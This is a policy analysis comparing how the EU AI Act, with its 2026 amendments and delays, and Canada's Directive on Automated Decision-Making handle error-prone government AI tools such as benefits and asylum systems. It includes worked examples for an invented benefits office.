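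A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a preparatory task for an assessment that a person then makes. The developer decides whether this exemption applies and must document and register that decision. Systems that profile people never qualify, so a tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which scored individual applicants, could not have used the exemption.

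An interview summariser like the Home Office's would be harder to classify. Its developer could call summarising a preparatory task, but a caseworker who reads the summary instead of the transcript is relying on it for the decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Duties that bear on unresolved errors

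The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or commissions one, then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A benefits agency that commissions its own tool is both a provider and a deployer.

| Article | Duty | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Reduce known and foreseeable risks as far as technically feasible, until the remaining risk is acceptable | Provider |
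| 9, testing | Test before use, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand | Provider |
| 15, accuracy | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions | Provider |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Provider |
| 26, use | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend use if it may present a risk | Deployer |
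| 27, rights | Assess the effects on people's rights before first use | Public bodies and some other deployers |

In the text published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that the remaining risk from "each hazard", as well as the overall risk, "is judged to be acceptable". A provider therefore can't simply offset a dangerous error pattern against a good average. If one group of claimants gets far more wrong decisions than everyone else, the provider has to judge separately whether the risk from that hazard is acceptable.

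The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving deployers technical information. This includes error patterns with no known cause, because even if the provider cannot design them away, it can warn deployers which cases go wrong more often.

The human oversight rules leave a larger gap. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system should be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the article does not require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. In the experiments described earlier, even doctors trained to evaluate AI output followed planted errors.

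The duty to suspend use also depends on judgement. Under Article 26, a deployer must stop using a system and inform the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. EU product law defines such a risk as one that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An agency that accepted a known error pattern at launch could therefore argue that it need not suspend the system unless the errors turn out worse than expected.

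In the rights assessment, a public body describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what the body will do if harm occurs. The body sends the result to the regulator but does not have to wait for approval. Deployers of most high-risk systems that help decide people's cases must also tell those people about the AI. The Home Office does not tell asylum claimants about the AI used in their cases.

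### Who chooses the numbers

The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds. The Act does not define a "probabilistic threshold", but one natural reading is an error limit combined with a level of confidence. For example, a provider might require 95% confidence that the system gets fewer than 5% of cases wrong. A tool that got 12 of 300 test cases wrong (4%) would not meet that requirement, because its true error rate could plausibly be above 6%.

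The Finnish benefits team needed to write down its threshold before testing. But a commercial provider earns nothing from a tool that fails its test, so it has a reason to choose an easy threshold. For benefits tools and most other systems on the high-risk list, the provider also checks its own compliance before launch, without an outside body.

A provider whose tool fails could also lower the threshold and test again. Article 9 does not clearly forbid this, but the provider must keep technical records that would let a regulator see what happened. The regulator can then order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. A public body that buys a tool can intervene earlier by writing its own thresholds into the contract, including one for each group of claimants it can identify.

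European technical standards may eventually narrow the choice. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Standards are more likely to settle how to measure accuracy than to set one error rate for every use.

The 2026 amendments may help providers find error patterns. A new Article 4a, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows providers in exceptional cases to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and providers must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This would help a provider that suspects its tool treats an ethnic group badly, but not one whose tool fails for a group with only a poor scanner in common, because finding that pattern requires better records.

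### Trials on real cases

Article 60 allows a provider to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it into service, alone or with the organisation that will use it. Among the conditions are these:

- The regulator approves the testing plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules that out.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six months if it notifies the regulator and explains why.
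- Participants give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without suffering for it.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- The provider and deployer can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Police may test a system without consent if asking would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

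Amsterdam's pilot lasted three months, so it would have met the time limit. But it covered every incoming application, which a trial based on consent could hardly do. Requiring consent protects claimants from being tested on against their will, though people who depend on a payment may not feel free to refuse. It also makes the sample less representative. If people with complicated claims decline more often, the trial will make the tool look better than it is.

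The reversibility condition covers the system's output, not everything that follows from it. An agency can pay a wrongly refused benefit two months late, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. A careful plan would therefore have a person confirm every refusal before it takes effect.

The 2026 amendments also let member states permit real-world tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. The new Article 60a includes the time limit and the consent requirement but doesn't require that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because a vehicle's movements can't be undone.

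### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the EU published the amending law on 24 July. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or policing, as 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component of a product, the date is 2 August 2028.

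The main reason was that technical standards and official guidance were late. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) explains that organisations need them to turn the Act's general requirements into working procedures, and that many standards were due only by late 2026. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists other guidelines still to come, including on part of Article 9.

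AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. It also reports that a separate exemption for machinery followed lobbying by the German chancellor.

Missing standards are a good reason to delay some of the duties. Without a delay, a provider might have paid for tests in 2026 that a new standard made obsolete a year later. But an agency doesn't need a technical standard to stop using a tool it has reason to think is dangerous, or to tell claimants that it uses AI. The EU postponed those duties too, when it could have delayed only the rules that depend on agreed methods of measurement.

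The delay may also encourage early launches. As passed in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance. An agency that launches a tool before December 2027 could therefore use it for years before the high-risk duties apply. Such an agency also has little reason to use Article 60's trial procedure, since it can put the tool straight into service. Other laws still limit what it can do, including the data protection rules on fully automated decisions that Morgan Lewis mentions.

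### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued Canada's directive to about 97 federal institutions. Some institutions, including the tax agency, are exempt under their own laws. In *Directive*, Mabkhout uses it as an example of an instrument that guides officials' discretion but is not truly legally binding.

Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated system to make or support a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 safeguard questions, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover topics such as the decision's effects on people, whether the department can reverse it, and what personal data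 the system uses. The safeguard questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

**impact score = risk points ÷ 169**

If the safeguards score at least 80% of their possible points (62 or more), the department first deducts 15% from the risk points. The resulting percentage places the system in one of four levels.

The deduction can lower a tool's level. For example, a benefits tool with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it in Level III. With 62 points for safeguards, its risk points fall to about 81 and its score to 48%, which puts it in Level II. The deduction would do the same for any tool with roughly 87 to 99 risk points. Deducting points for good safeguards is reasonable, but a tool that moves down a level is also exempt from some of the directive's stricter conditions.

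The instructions also handle uncertainty badly. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it counts an unknown as low risk. A team that had not investigated a problem could therefore get a lower impact score than one that had found it. The department must complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, when it should have fewer unknown answers.

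### What each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its version of April 2023, sets these requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
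| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Testing for bias | Before launch | Before launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval | No special approval | No special approval | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

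The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes improved testing and monitoring and made senior officials more accountable. The four levels remain, and peer review and human involvement still depend on them. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI governance, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

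The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set out the proposals behind the amendments in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). It suggested testing for accuracy as well as bias, recording complaints and human overrides, and requiring an assistant deputy minister's approval at the two lower levels. It did not propose a maximum error rate.

The bias test covers "unintended biases and other factors that may unfairly impact the outcomes". This wording is broad enough to include a poor scanner at one branch office. But the directive only requires a department to have a testing process and does not set a minimum acceptable result.

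The department must publish the peer reviewer's full findings or a plain-language summary before launch. The reviewer can be a university researcher, a government expert or a contractor paid by the department. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also recommends involving affected groups where possible. The department must consult the reviewer but can launch without their consent. Publication still gives the department a reason to take criticism seriously, because a journalist or claimant could later point to a warning it ignored.

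### Canadian pilots and exceptions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a pilot as production if its output contributes to decisions about real clients, so the directive applies in full. The US memorandum M-25-21, by contrast, exempts pilots from its minimum practices. The Canadian directive does not cover systems run on sample data, or in a test environment where nobody uses the results for real decisions, so a department that wants to avoid the paperwork has a reason to choose these safer tests.

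The guide also covers systems that summarize client information for officers deciding eligibility. A Canadian department with a tool like the Home Office's could not avoid the directive by saying that a human makes the decision.

A department must comply again if it significantly changes a system, for example by upgrading its analytical capabilities or using it for a different group of clients. Routine maintenance and minor retraining do not count. A supplier's update like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025 might or might not count as a significant change, and the department might not know until it had tested the new version.

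A Canadian department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government-wide architecture board for an exception, which amounts to a waiver. The responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must approve the request first. In the United States, an agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver, so Canada puts the decision further from the people who want to launch the tool. But under the guide, the department need only give a rationale, whereas M-25-21 limits the grounds for a waiver.

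### Evidence on Canadian compliance

Nobody appears to have published a full count of the Canadian systems that comply with the directive. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, said in reply to a member of Parliament's written question (*Inquiry of Ministry*, 2023) that no one had ever found it in breach. It also reported a perfect score on the compliance questions in a government management review and said it had published more impact assessments than any other department. This is evidence that the department followed the procedure, but not that its systems were accurate.

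The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted only 22 published assessments. In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of them, about 160 systems, were in production. The gap between 22 and 160 does not prove that departments broke the rules, because the register came more than a year after the count, and many of the systems do internal work such as translation or document search and may not support decisions about clients.

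The register is little help in finding unresolved errors. Das and colleagues found that many entries mention no risks, limitations or errors, even for tools that classify or summarise. According to the entry for a system that verifies identity documents, the system works "when certain criteria are met". They think this wording plays down the uncertainty caused by poor images and new kinds of fraud. Entries also rarely explain how staff learn to recognise a system's failures. The researchers studied what departments disclosed, so departments may hold test results that the register leaves out. The government calls the register an early version and compiled it from existing documents, so later editions could include error rates.

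### NIST's voluntary framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, is voluntary. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Once an organisation has mapped a system's context and likely effects, it should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy it. After measuring the risks, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed, and documents the risks that remain. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, but it advises organisations to stop safely if severe harm is already occurring or significant harm is imminent.

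### One benefits tool under both sets of rules

The invented benefits office shows how the European and Canadian rules differ. Its tool gets 900 of 10,000 yearly claims wrong, and 600 of those errors fall on a group of 1,000 people for reasons nobody can explain. The office developed the tool itself, so in Europe the office would be both provider and deployer.

| What the office wants to do | EU AI Act, once the duties apply | Canadian directive |
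|---|---|---|
| Test the tool on past claims | Allowed | Allowed, outside the directive |
| Try it on real claims | Allowed for up to a year, with the regulator's approval, claimants' consent and reversible output | Allowed on the same conditions as general use |
| Launch it after it misses a threshold set beforehand | Stopped until the tool complies | No threshold required, so officials decide |
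| Launch it after it meets the overall threshold, with the error pattern unexplained | The office judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The deputy head decides at Level III |
| Keep using it after finding more errors than expected | Must suspend use if the risk exceeds what is acceptable | Officials decide, using the results of monitoring |

In Europe, whether the tool passes depends largely on the accuracy the office required in writing before the test. At 91%, the tool would meet a requirement of 90% but not one of 92%. Article 9 does not expressly require a separate threshold for each group, but the office must still judge the hazard to the 1,000 people separately. It could not simply argue that total errors with caseworker review would fall from the existing process's 400 to 360, because 24% of the group would still get a wrong decision. The office would have difficulty defending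 that figure to a regulator. But the regulator does not have to approve the tool before launch, so the office makes the first judgement itself.

A European trial could be large enough to be useful. The office handles about 5,000 claims in six months. If 15% of claimants consented, and members of the group consented as often as everyone else, the trial would include 750 claims, about 75 of them from the group. The office needs 74 claims from the group without an error to show that a repair has brought the group's error rate below the old 4%. If members of the group consented only half as often, the trial would need nearly the full year.

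In Canada, the required safeguards depend more on the tool's level than on its test result. With the 95 risk points from the earlier example, the tool would be in Level II with the 15% deduction and Level III without it. At Level III, a person has to make every final decision and the deputy head has to approve the launch. If reviewers caught 60% of the 900 errors, 360 wrong decisions would remain. At Level II, the 2023 version of the directive lets the system decide alone, which would leave all 900, though the office could choose to keep human review.

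The Canadian bias test should reveal the error pattern if the office has recorded what the group has in common, and the peer reviewer might publish the pattern. The directive does not require the deputy head to refuse approval after reading the review.

Both sets of rules would allow the office to limit the tool to the other 9,000 claims if the office can identify the group's claims in advance. In Europe, it could exclude the group from the tool's intended purpose, and in Canada, it could describe the narrower use in its impact assessment.
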